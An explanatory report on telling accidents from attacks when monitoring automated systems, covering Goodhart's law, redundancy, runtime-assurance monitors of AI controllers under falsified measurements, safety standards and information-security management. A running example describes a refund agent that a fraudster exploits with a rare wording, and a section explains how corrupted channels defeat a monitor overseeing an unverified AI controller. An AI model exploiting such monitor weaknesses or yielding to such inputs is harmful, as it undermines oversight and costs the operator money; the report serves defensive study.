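The 91% figure also assumes that the excess continues at the same rate. A faulty update will usually keep causing errors until someone repairs it, so a slow alarm costs money but should sound eventually. An attacker may stop or change her method when she notices an investigation. The retailer might then see a month with no excess and conclude that it had fixed a flaw that was still there. To calculate the alarm's power against such an attacker, the retailer would have to model how she responds to the alarm, and it has much less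 evidence about that than about its own software.

### When a metric becomes a target

People inside the organisation respond to metrics too. If the retailer pays reviewers a bonus for every month with fewer than five wrongful refunds, they have a reason to record doubtful cases as goodwill payments, which would lower the count without reducing the losses.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its original form, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote, the law is that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down when someone tries to use it as a means of control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four mechanisms that they distinguish:

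- **Regressional:** selecting for a metric also selects for its difference from the goal. If the retailer tries ten versions of the agent and keeps the one with the fewest wrongful refunds in a month, it may have chosen a lucky version.
- **Extremal:** the relationship between metric and goal changes at extreme values. An agent that refused every request would make no wrongful refunds, but it would also withhold money that customers were owed.
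- **Causal:** changing the metric does not change the goal, because the link between them was never causal. Refusals may rise during attacks, but making the agent refuse less often will not reduce the number of attackers.
- **Adversarial:** someone deliberately games the metric, as the reviewers do when they relabel payments to earn a bonus.

How much damage this does depends on how far the metric can differ from the goal. Let G be what the retailer wants, M the metric and ξ the gap between them, so that M = G + ξ. When the retailer selects for ever higher M, it may be selecting for high G or for high ξ. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends critically on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If large gaps are common enough, pushing the metric further can harm the goal. The paper calls this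 the strong form of Goodhart's law, as distinct from the weak form, in which further optimisation is useless but not harmful.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) removes the assumption that G and ξ are independent and finds that the relationship between them can be just as important. Its model still doesn't include an attacker, so it does not predict what happens when one tries to make ξ large.

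A distorted metric does not prove an attack either, since accidents can also distort metrics. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists accidental steering alongside deliberate failures such as input spoofing. As one safeguard, the retailer could use a second measurement that is not tied to a bonus, such as an outside auditor's check of a random sample of refunds.

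### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers often protect a measurement by taking it more than once. Suppose three sensors measure the pressure in a tank, and a valve shuts when at least two of them report that it is too high. Each sensor has a 0.001 chance of missing high pressure, independently of the others. The vote fails only if two or three sensors fail together:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

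That is about three failures in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single sensor. But sensors are rarely fully independent. Damp may get into all three, or one technician may calibrate them all wrongly. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three, that cause makes the vote fail 50 times in a million. The total is about 53, nearly 18 times the estimate for independent sensors. Adding two more sensors of the same type would almost eliminate the failures from independent causes but would not reduce the 50 from the shared cause.

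An attacker can be worse than either kind of failure. If all three sensors send their readings through one network device and she controls it, she can change every reading, and the vote gives no protection. The figure of 0.001 is irrelevant to her chance of taking over the device. The retailer can estimate the rate of independent failures from each sensor's record and the rate of common-cause failures from how often sensors have failed together, but it can't use either record to predict how often someone will gain control of the device.

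The retailer might try to apply the same idea by having three language models vote on each refund. All three would read the customer's message, which makes it a shared path. Counting how often the models make the same mistake in ordinary traffic would reveal some common-cause failures, but it would not show how they respond to a message written to mislead them. A check against the order database would be more useful than a fourth model, as long as customers cannot change the database.

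### Judging safety from falsified measurements

Mathematics can partly answer how many false measurements a monitor can tolerate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a mobile phone network in which an AI controller balances the load between cells, the areas that base stations serve. The AI controller is unverified, so a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified one if a cell approaches overload, an arrangement called runtime assurance. Earlier guarantees for it assumed that the monitor's measurements were correct or contained only random errors. Engineers can use the rate of random errors to calculate a limit on the risk, but errors that an attacker chooses have no such rate.

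Let q be the number of measurement channels the attacker controls. Al-Eryani's condition requires the remaining channels to still determine the system's state after any 2q channels are removed. A tank with three identical pressure sensors satisfies this for q = 1, because any one sensor is enough to give the pressure. For q = 2, the tank would need five.

The number is 2q because the monitor does not know which channels are false. If two different states could each explain the readings with at most q false channels, their predictions differ on at most 2q channels. If the remaining channels are enough to determine the state, the two states cannot both fit the readings.

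In Al-Eryani's model, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a monitor that interrupts the AI controller only when the system has actually left its normal range. The proof assumes noiseless measurements, an immediate switch, a fixed set of corrupted channels, and an AI controller that can push the system into the states the monitor cannot see. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. The monitor can then only narrow the state down to a set of possibilities, and it may fail if its statistical test wrongly excludes the true one.

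The requirement can be easier to meet if the monitor needs to determine only whether the system is safe, which may take less information than determining its full state. In a simulated ring of six cells, the original requirement allowed one corrupted channel. A safety rule about a single cell allowed two, and a rule about the total load allowed three, but some other rules gave no improvement.

The operator can also add measurements that the attacker cannot alter. In the simulation, six channels came from handsets, which an attacker might own, and others came from counters inside the base stations. With three counters, the monitor could tolerate two corrupted channels without information about which types of channel were trustworthy. With that information, it could tolerate corruption of all six handset channels, because the counters were sufficient by themselves. With only two counters, it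 could tolerate one corrupted channel, whether or not it had that information. These numbers apply to one small, simplified network, but an operator can do the same calculation for its own layout before deployment.

If the condition does not hold, the operator must choose between safety and availability. The monitor can hand over control whenever any state that fits the readings is dangerous. This keeps the system safe as long as the true state is among those the monitor checks, but it also lets an attacker force a handover whenever she likes. The retailer would face a similar problem if it sent every doubtful refund to a person, because an attacker could create enough doubtful cases to overwhelm the staff.

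Agreement between sources is a poor substitute for a trusted measurement. Al-Eryani tested a trust score that rated five AI agents by how well their reports agreed. The score worked well when one agent was wrong by accident, dropping from 1.00 to 0.02 for that agent. It failed when an attacker misled the agents consistently. No agent's score fell below 0.48, even as the system left its safe range.

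### Signs that separate accident from attack

An attacker may not need to falsify any measurements. In another of Al-Eryani's scenarios, an attacker uses her own phones to put real extra load on a cell. The measurements are true, and they could look just like those from a crowd arriving for a concert. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of computer-controlled physical systems, treats an attack as a deliberately induced fault, which can cause an error in the system's estimate of its own state, which can lead to a failure. An accidental fault can lead to a failure through the same steps, so data on the failure may not show whether the fault was deliberate.

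Data from earlier points in a system can help distinguish accidents from attacks. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that manage solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. It points out that anomaly detectors show that something is abnormal but not why, and that physical measurements alone don't reliably show the cause. Its method compares the reading in the field with the values in the network message and the software's log.

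In one of the five test cases, all three values agreed but were far outside the normal range, which pointed to a fault. In another, the field reading was about 1.16 million while the message and the log both had 1.43 million, which pointed to tampering in transit. In a third, the inputs agreed and were normal, but a later value inside the program was wrong because an attacker had corrupted the program's memory.

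The fifth case shows how the method can fail. A real fault had occurred, but an attacker had also altered the message. The analyst found the mismatch and blamed the whole incident on the attack. A form that allows only one cause would encourage this mistake, so the retailer's incident log should allow several causes, as well as "unknown".

Comparing records works best when an attacker has changed one of them. If a fraudster types the rare wording into the chat, the conversation, the refund decision and the payment record will all agree, just as they would for an innocent customer. The retailer then has to look for patterns across conversations. The weight of any sign depends on how much more often it occurs in attacks than in accidents:

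odds of attack after the sign = odds before × P(sign if attack) / P(sign if accident)

**Persistence.** Attackers often try again, so repeated alarms from one account are more suspicious than a single alarm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 accounts belongs to an attacker, and the detector again flags 99% of hostile conversations and 1% of ordinary ones. The chance that an account is hostile is about 1% after one alarm, about 50% after two alarms in two conversations, and 99% after three in three. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

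These figures assume that false alarms occur independently. But a customer whose writing style triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more, and so will one whose parcels keep going missing. Waiting also gives more time to an attacker, who may need only one successful conversation.

**Targeting.** Accidents should follow the pattern of ordinary use, while attackers tend to choose targets that benefit them. If 2% of orders cost more than £1,000, the chance that at least three of four unrelated wrongful refunds involve such orders is about 3 in 100,000. Such a cluster would be strong evidence of fraud if accidents were equally likely on all orders, but the agent might be misreading the comma in "£1,000", an accidental fault that affects the same orders. Staff may also check large refunds more carefully and so find more of the errors in them.

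**Links between accounts.** Forty wrongful refunds to accounts that share a bank card suggest one person or group. Accidents usually affect unrelated customers. Shared addresses and internet connections are weaker evidence, since families, student halls and offices share them too. An attack can also come from accounts with no visible links, because the retailer sees only the details customers give it. If someone posts the rare wording online, hundreds of unconnected people may use it, some to get money they are not owed and others without knowing anything is wrong.

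**Change after a fix.** After the retailer blocks the rare wording, an accidental flaw should not reappear under other wordings. If new wordings with the same effect appear within days, particularly from the same accounts, somebody is probably adapting to the fix. This is a more direct sign of intent than the others because it is a response to the defender. But honest customers also rephrase a request after a refusal, and the fix may have introduced a new fault.

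A fall in failures after a fix is much weaker evidence. An attacker may have given up for the moment, or the alarm may have been due to chance. If ordinary use still produces an average of one wrongful refund a month, then after a month with five, the next month has a 99.6% chance of having fewer than five, even if nobody fixes anything.

Multiplying the signs' effects on the odds is valid only if the signs are independent given each possible cause. Suppose a software update makes the agent reject valid refund requests from students in one hall of residence. The students complain repeatedly, share an internet connection and change their wording after each refusal. The retailer would see persistence, links and adaptation, all caused by one accidental fault.

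## Standards: what functional safety requires to be monitored

Five wrongful refunds in a month are alarming only if the retailer expected fewer. Functional-safety standards require this kind of comparison. Before a plant opens, its engineers must write down how often they expect danger to arise and how often they expect the protection against it to fail. Once the plant is running, the operator must check both figures against experience.

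The central standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. One example is the pressure sensor, controller and shut-off valve on a tank. Engineers call each time the tank needs this protection a demand. Several industries have their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for refineries, chemical plants and other process industries.

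### From design target to service record

IEC 61508 divides the safety lifecycle into 16 phases, which *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) sorts into four groups. In the first group, engineers identify the hazards and decide which safety functions the plant needs and how reliable each must be. The other three cover planning, design and installation, and operation, which can last 30 years or more. If the operator later changes a pressure limit, the engineers may have to revise the hazard analysis.

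A safety integrity level (SIL) sets the reliability required of one safety function, so calling a whole plant "SIL 2" makes no sense. If the function is needed less than once a year on average, the SIL limits its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). If it is needed more often or operates continuously, the SIL limits its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures at that rate |
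|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

For software, these ranges mostly reflect how carefully it was developed rather than measured failure rates. A worn valve fails at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from records of similar valves. A software flaw is a systematic fault. Every copy of the program contains it, and the same conditions trigger it every time, as the rare wording does in the refund agent. According to the draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. Developers may still claim that a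 function meets its target if they have met all the standard's requirements, which become stricter at higher levels. SIL 3 software has therefore been developed with a prescribed degree of care, but nobody has necessarily watched it run for thousands of years' worth of operation or attacked it.

During operation, staff record and classify each failure. The most important are dangerous undetected failures, such as a valve that has stuck open without setting off an alarm, because they stay hidden until someone tests the valve or it has to close. Lundteigen explains that specialists regularly recalculate the rate of these failures and work out a new PFD. If the new PFD is higher than the SIL allows, the operator has to test more often and should consider replacing the equipment.

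The first edition of IEC 61511 required companies to monitor demands on the safety system as well as equipment failures (IEC, 2003). The assumptions behind the risk analysis, including the probable demand rate, had to be described in detail, and in operation the company had to compare actual demands with that rate. It also had to monitor the cause of each demand, the action that followed, which equipment failed, and the cause of any false trips, which are unnecessary plant shutdowns triggered by the system. A second edition replaced this text in 2016, but *Validating SIS Performance Assumptions*, from the certification company exida, still lists the periodic comparison of actual with assumed performance among the standard's requirements.

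### When demand is higher than assumed

The reason for counting demands is a simple formula:

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD

Suppose a chemical company will tolerate one dangerous overpressure in a tank every 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. Its engineers assume the pressure will reach the limit once in five years, or 0.2 a year, and they install a shutdown function with a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. The hazard rate is 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001 a year, which meets the target.

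After five years, the log contains four demands instead of one. The valve closed each time, so nobody was hurt and the accident count would be zero. But the observed demand rate is 0.8 a year, which puts the hazard rate at 0.004 a year, or one overpressure in 250 years. That is four times the risk the company agreed to tolerate.

Four demands are not many, so the company should ask whether it was just unlucky. If the true rate were still one in five years, only about 2% of five-year periods would have four or more demands, so the original assumption is probably wrong. The company can't yet say by how much, because the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.2 to 2 a year.

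To meet its target again, the company needs a PFD of 0.001 / 0.8, or 0.00125, which is still in the SIL 2 range. An auditor who checks only that the tank has the SIL 2 function its design requires would find nothing wrong.

More frequent testing can make up the difference. If hidden faults appear at a steady rate λ and staff test the valve at intervals of τ, a fault goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the PFD is about λτ/2. A PFD of 0.005 with yearly tests implies λ = 0.01 a year, and testing every three months would lower the PFD to 0.00125. Lundteigen cautions that extra tests compensate for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable. In this case, the company would do better to find out why the pressure keeps rising, because the valve was never the problem.

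Process Online's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* describes a plant whose safety system had not changed since installation and was regularly tested by staff. But a change in how other equipment was operated and maintained had made demands on the system more frequent, and the recalculated requirement was SIL 3, a hundred times more risk reduction than the system provided. The article gives the new demand rate both as one a year and as 0.1 a year, so its arithmetic is doubtful, but more frequent demands do require more risk reduction. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* makes a similar calculation and finds that hazardous events can occur at nearly ten times the tolerable rate even when the safety function meets its design criteria. It adds that process companies cannot validate the assumed demand rate before they start operating.

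If demands become more frequent than one a year, the function leaves the low-demand category. IEC 61511 then permits either probability of failure on demand (PFD) or failures per hour as the measure, and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) notes that the standard gives no guidance on which to choose.

The retailer could keep the same records. Suppose it adds an automatic check that compares each refund with the order record before paying it, and the check misses one wrongful refund in 100. The agent ordinarily attempts one wrongful refund a month, so the retailer should lose money about once in eight years. If a fraudster then uses the rare wording 6,000 times a month, the number of blocked refunds rises from about one a month to nearly 6,000. A count of demands on the check would reveal this attack within hours.

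But the formula's predicted loss of 60 wrongful refunds a month is wrong, because it assumes that the check's misses are random. A fraudster who learns which orders the check gets wrong will claim on those, so the check will miss every one of these claims and the count of blocked refunds will not rise. Counting demands is therefore a poor way to detect an attacker who has got past the protection, though it works well for one whom the protection stops.

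### Safety performance indicators

A self-driving car has to handle thousands of kinds of situation, whereas a pressure valve has one job and a clear condition for when it must act. The car's developer argues for its safety in a safety case, where each broad claim rests on narrower ones. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to keep checking those claims after release, using safety performance indicators (SPIs).

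An SPI consists of a metric and a threshold tied to a particular claim. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a car fails to give way to pedestrians at no more than one crossing in 10,000. The metric is the number of failures to give way per 10,000 crossings, and the threshold is one. If the fleet fails at three crossings per 10,000, the developer has evidence against the claim and every broader claim that rests on it.

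If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim it monitors is false. But Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. For instance, the cars might count only the pedestrians they detect, and so leave out the most dangerous failures. A large safety case also has too many claims for each to have its own indicator.

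Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, say that after a violation engineers should look for the root cause and reassess the risk attached to the claim. They may then have to correct the safety case, retrain or update the software, or add indicators for an unforeseen hazard. Meanwhile, the operator can restrict the fleet by lowering its speed, keeping it out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, taking it off the road. A large fleet leaves less time for these steps because it meets the same hazard more often.

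This procedure is the same whether the cause was an accident or an attack. If someone sticks tape on road signs so that cars misread the speed limit, a safety performance indicator (SPI) for speeding will register the speeding just as it would if a faulty camera had caused it. An SPI can therefore serve as an alarm for both accidents and attacks, provided that the people who investigate it consider both causes.

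UL 4600 requires developers to use leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, and not only lagging ones. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) recommended collecting leading indicators because collisions are too rare to support estimates of future risk. But they acknowledged that nobody had yet established how these indicators correlate with risk, or could do so before deployment.

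Suppose one fleet brakes hard twice as often as another, and a regulator wants to know whether it also has twice as many collisions. If the true rates are two collisions and one collision per million miles, each fleet must drive roughly 23 million miles for the regulator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By then both fleets will probably have had several software updates, and the relationship between hard braking and collisions may have changed.

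A fall in hard braking could mean that the cars are anticipating danger better, but it could also mean that they have stopped reacting to it, in which case less braking would indicate more risk. Road conditions also complicate the comparison. Perren and colleagues recommended separating the data by the variables that affect risk and collecting equivalent data on human drivers, which did not exist in a systematic form.

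To address this uncertainty, UL 4600 recommends that developers compare the leading indicators' predictions with later results from the lagging ones, and recalibrate. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One of these records any loss that occurs without a prior violation lower down in the safety case. This is a sensible check, but it can reveal a failure of the warning system only after the failure has happened.

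Recalibration is harder when the harm comes from attackers. Near misses are useful warnings of accidents because the same faults cause both, and which one occurs is a matter of chance. An attacker has good reason to avoid near misses. She can practise on her own car or in a simulator, so the first event in the fleet's data may be the collision. A leading indicator validated on years of accidents could therefore give no warning of an attack.

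### From operating data to failure probabilities

An SPI violation shows that a claim is doubtful, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes a way to calculate this. The method starts with a diagram of the events that could lead to an accident and the barriers that could prevent it, each with a probability. It updates these probabilities with operating data and uses the diagram to calculate a new estimate of the risk.

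Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with the help of a camera and a neural network. One barrier switches off the network's guidance when it becomes unreliable, for example because something obscures the runway markings. In the example, this barrier worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, so its initial probability of success is 75%. To get aircraft off the runway faster, the operator then lets the network steer for longer before the barrier steps in. In the next ten taxi operations, the barrier fails to meet its original requirement four times. Denney and Pai add the new results to the old ones:

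updated probability of success = (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71%

The four failures are also evidence that obscured markings are more common than expected, so the estimate of how often they occur rises from 5% to 6.7%. With both changes, the estimated chance that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi operations. Denney and Pai divide the new figure by the approved one to get what they call the risk ratio, which is about 1.5 here. The aircraft stays in the same category of the aviation risk matrix, so the category alone would not show this increase.

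In the last step of the example, the operator also delays emergency braking, and the estimate rises to 24 per 100,000, or 15 times the approved level. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins practical drift. Each change seems harmless because nothing bad has followed. No aircraft has left the runway in the example, so a lagging indicator would reinforce the operator's impression that operations were safe.

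The same example shows that a threshold can easily mislead. Denney and Pai derive an indicator that allows at most two barrier failures in ten operations. But a barrier that works 75% of the time, as the tests suggested, would fail three or more times in 47% of such samples. A violation is therefore only weak evidence that anything has changed. The updated probability reflects this better, since it falls by only four percentage points.

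A single failure probability for each barrier can hide large differences between conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides a system's operating conditions into situations, such as a clear day or a foggy dawn, and estimates a separate failure probability for each. It tests the method on an image-recognition model that detects people, vehicles and other objects in photographs taken from cars.

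The model found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in the test photographs, or 65%. On clear days it also found 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22. Herd and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, so that small samples do not give extreme results:

estimated probability of detection = (5 + 1) / (22 + 2) = 25%

With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. An engineer can conclude that the model needs more testing in fog, and that the car should perhaps not drive itself in fog until that testing is done. The engineer could not draw either conclusion from the overall figure of 65%, despite its very small margin of error.

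The method can also handle uncertainty about which situation the car is in. If the system is 80% sure of fog and 20% sure of clear weather when it misses a pedestrian, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather. Systematic mistakes in recognising the weather distort the estimates more. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to the foggy dawn, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. There were only 22 genuine cases, so a few wrong ones shifted it visibly.

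These results come from a standard set of photographs and a simulation, so they show that the calculation works but not that it predicts failures on the road. The calculation also depends on the failure probability being roughly constant within each situation.

Separate estimates are more useful than a pooled one when an attacker can choose the situation. Someone who wants the car to miss a pedestrian can wait for fog, when the relevant figure is 25% instead of 65%. But separate estimates cover only the situations that engineers have already listed. An attacker who designs a jacket that the model does not recognise as clothing on a person creates a new situation with no data. Adding an "attack" category would not help much, because its failure probability would change whenever the attacker improved the design.

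Denney and Pai's method has the same limit. They define practical drift as the result of operational trade-offs and explicitly distinguish it from deliberate attempts to subvert safety. Their update also assumes independent trials with a fixed chance of success, which would not hold if someone deliberately obscured the runway markings.

### AI and attacks in the new IEC 61508

Lundteigen reads the current edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in the safety function at all, and gives several reasons why a trained model would struggle to meet its requirements. Engineers have to show that software meets its specification, but a trained model's specification is only implicit in its training data. They also can't review a neural network line by line. The refund agent has the same problem, since no document states what it will do with each possible wording of a request.

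The standard's third edition is expected in early 2027, according to *Standards Development* by the 61508 Association, an industry group that takes part in the revision. The standard's listing, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), recorded the end of voting on 13 November 2026, with the text at the proof stage and still unpublished.

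The new edition uses a scheme from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, which sorts AI technology into three classes. Broadly, existing safety standards are adequate for class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for class III. The IEC draft of 2025 covers class I software directly, and class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no equivalent provision for class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it.

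A company with a class III model would therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the model, such as a conventional function that limits what the model can do. A simple example is a £50 cap on unapproved refunds. The company can specify the cap exactly, test it, and count how often the agent tries to exceed it, all without understanding the model.

The third edition does much less to address attacks. According to the IEC listing, its security requirements apply only to the hazard and risk analysis, where engineers must consider malevolent and unauthorised actions. For other security matters, it refers them to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, and to the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. The 2025 draft adds that if a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, the company must take protective measures in every relevant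 phase of the lifecycle. It leaves the choice of measures, and how to check that they still work, to the security standards.

This division of labour has a technical reason. The formula for the hazard rate multiplies the demand rate by the PFD, which is correct only if the protection is no more likely to fail when needed than at any other time. IEC 61511 already warns about common causes, such as a fault that drives up the pressure through the control system and also disables similar equipment in the shutdown system. An intruder can cause this combination deliberately by disabling the valve and then raising the pressure.

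### The security environment

The technical report IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Its central concept is the security environment, an area in which all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective. Inside it, safety engineers can reason about random faults and human error much as they did before plants had internet connections. Security specialists are responsible for maintaining the environment.

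The report keeps safety and security work in separate domains, each with its own activities and people, and treats their risk assessments as parts of a broader one. It also recommends joint activities over the lifecycle and an analysis of trade-offs between safety and security. A password on an emergency stop, for instance, keeps intruders out but could delay an operator in a crisis. This shared procedure keeps the measurements separate and does not require a metric that combines accidents with attacks.

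The arrangement makes every SIL conditional. A PFD of 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 range, describes the shutdown function only while the security environment holds. Let q be the probability that an intruder has disabled the function by the time the tank needs it. Then:

overall PFD = (1 − q) × 0.0005 + q × 1

If q is 1%, the overall PFD is about 0.0105. The function drops from SIL 3 to SIL 1, although its sensor, controller and valve are as reliable as before. They would probably pass their next test if the intruder restored them beforehand. The intruder accounts for about 95% of the failures, so a better valve would barely reduce the PFD.

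Maintenance records provide the 0.0005 but not q, just as the records of the three pressure sensors could not be used to predict a takeover of their shared network device. The company could monitor whether the countermeasures are in place, for example by checking that nobody has changed the controller's program or opened a new network connection. Such checks can show that the security environment has broken down. But the company cannot derive a probability from a clean result, because an intruder may have used a route that nobody is checking.

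### Grading the attacker instead of the failure

IEC 62443 does not need q because it grades protection by the type of attacker. Its four security levels are numbered like the four SILs but describe attackers. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, such as an employee opening the wrong control screen. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means and few resources. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means and specialist knowledge of control systems, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources and high motivation.

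A step from SIL 2 to SIL 3 reduces the permitted failure probability tenfold. A step from security level 2 to level 3 means that the protection should withstand a more capable attacker, but it puts no number on how often such an attacker will appear or succeed. A company can't add the two levels, average them or use one to make up for a shortfall in the other. A SIL 3 function with level 1 protection rarely fails by accident, but a moderately competent attacker could disable it.

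The two scales also require different evidence during operation. A company can use a record of demands and failures to show that a function no longer meets its SIL, but to show that a system no longer meets its security level, it needs to know what attackers of a given kind can now do. For example, a tool that once took a specialist team months to write may become available for download. Level 2 attackers can then use level 3 methods against the system, even though nothing inside the plant has changed.

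Medical-device regulation also separates safety risks from security risks. Manufacturers normally assess the risk of a fault by combining the probability of harm with its severity. In its 2023 guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration explained that this method does not work for attacks, because historical data and models cannot supply the likelihood of a security incident. It told manufacturers to assess exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could use a vulnerability, and described safety and security risk management as distinct but connected processes.

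The refund agent's flaw would receive very different grades under the two approaches. A manager might leave it until the next planned update because it is rare in ordinary use. Its exploitability is moderate while the wording that triggers it is secret, and very high once that wording appears on a public forum. The retailer's traffic might look normal at that moment, so the retailer would have to monitor the forum to notice the change.

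## Standards: monitoring in information-security and AI management systems

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for information-security management systems, and a company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets them. The standard covers decisions such as who at a retailer should check a public forum for its agent's rare wording, how often they should check, and whom they should tell. Unlike IEC 61508, which ties each safety integrity level to a range of failure probabilities, ISO/IEC 27001 sets no limit on how often anything may go wrong.

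### Clause 9 of ISO/IEC 27001

Clause 9 covers performance evaluation and has three parts. Under the first, on monitoring and measurement, the company must decide what to measure, how, when, and who will do it. It must also decide who will evaluate the results and when, and it must keep the results as evidence. Measuring and evaluating can be separate jobs, so the retailer could have an analyst count suspicious refunds daily and a security manager evaluate the counts monthly.

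The second part is internal audit, in which an impartial auditor checks at planned intervals whether the management system meets the standard, follows the company's own rules and works in practice. The third is management review, in which top managers look at the measurements, the audit findings and the state of the risk assessment, and decide what to change.

Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. Suppose the retailer's rules require someone to read the forum every weekday. If the reader goes on holiday and nobody replaces her, that is a nonconformity, even if nothing appeared on the forum while she was away. If she reads it every weekday but someone posts the wording on a different forum, she has followed the rule and the retailer still loses money. An audit is good at finding the first problem, but to find the second, someone has to ask whether the rule was the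 right one.

Under the clause, methods should also give comparable and reproducible results, which is easier to achieve for accidents than for attacks. The retailer could send its agent the same 300 attack messages every quarter and get comparable results. But its engineers will fix the agent against those messages, so the score will improve even if new messages work just as well as before. If the retailer instead hires new testers each quarter and lets them invent their own methods, a rise from two successful attacks to five might only mean that it hired better testers. A company should do both kinds of test and report them separately, though it could easily settle for the fixed messages because they look better in an audit.

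### How to build a measure

ISO/IEC 27004 gives guidance on choosing and building measures for clause 9. The current edition dates from 2016, and a third edition should appear by 2028. Its model starts with an information need, such as whether the refund agent is becoming less reliable. The company then counts wrongful refunds and conversations, and these direct counts are its base measures. Dividing the first by the second gives a derived measure, wrongful refunds per conversation. Comparing that rate with a criterion, such as a limit of three per million, gives an indicator that a manager can act on.

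For each measure, the company should write down the formula, the target, the frequency, the data source and the people responsible. To do this, it has to decide details that a name like "refund error rate" doesn't specify, such as whether two wrongful refunds to a customer in one conversation count as one error or two. The standard's annex has 35 example measures in this form.

ISO/IEC 27004 distinguishes performance measures from effectiveness measures. A performance measure shows how much of its planned work a company has carried out, such as the share of staff who have finished their security training. An effectiveness measure shows how that work affected security. Suppose the retailer's reviewers examined every alarm within a day and its testers carried out all four planned attack tests this year. Both performance measures would be at 100%, even if the share of testers who obtained a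 refund rose from two in ten to six in ten over those four tests.

Companies have good reason to prefer performance measures, which are easy to collect and mostly under the company's control. But these measures do help readers interpret the other figures. For example, if reviewers examined only 30% of alarms, a report of no confirmed attacks is weak evidence that none occurred.

The guidance still leaves each company to choose its own measures, so two companies' figures can rarely be compared. Even companies that all follow ISO/IEC 27001 have to agree on common measures separately if they want comparable figures. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute tried to solve this with a catalogue of security indicators, first released in 2013, which covers attempted and successful threats, risky behaviour by users, vulnerabilities and nonconformities.

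### The harmonised structure and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO's management-system standards, on subjects such as quality, the environment and safety at work, follow a template called the harmonised structure. It gives them identical clause numbers and titles, common definitions and identical core text. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2023), uses this template, so its clause 9, like theirs, consists of monitoring and measurement, internal audit and management review.

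The standard repeats ISO's common definition of monitoring and defines performance as a measurable result, which may be quantitative or qualitative. According to a note, "performance" covers the results of both using AI systems and the management system, and the context makes clear which one applies. The context may not be clear in a slide for directors, where "Performance was 98%" could mean that the agent handled 98% of refund requests correctly or that staff completed 98% of their scheduled reviews.

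ISO/IEC 42001 also has a list of controls, measures that maintain or modify risk. A company compares its own controls with the list and must justify any it leaves out. One control covers the operation of an AI system, which must include at least repairs, updates, support, and monitoring of the system and its performance. Another requires the company to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. The guidance on operation mentions ordinary errors and failures as well as threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

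The same control therefore applies to accidents and attacks, but it does not set a limit on the number of errors. One log may not be enough to detect both. A record of the conversation and the order may be enough to show that the agent misread a delivery date, but the retailer also has to log payment details to see that forty refunds went to accounts with the same bank card.

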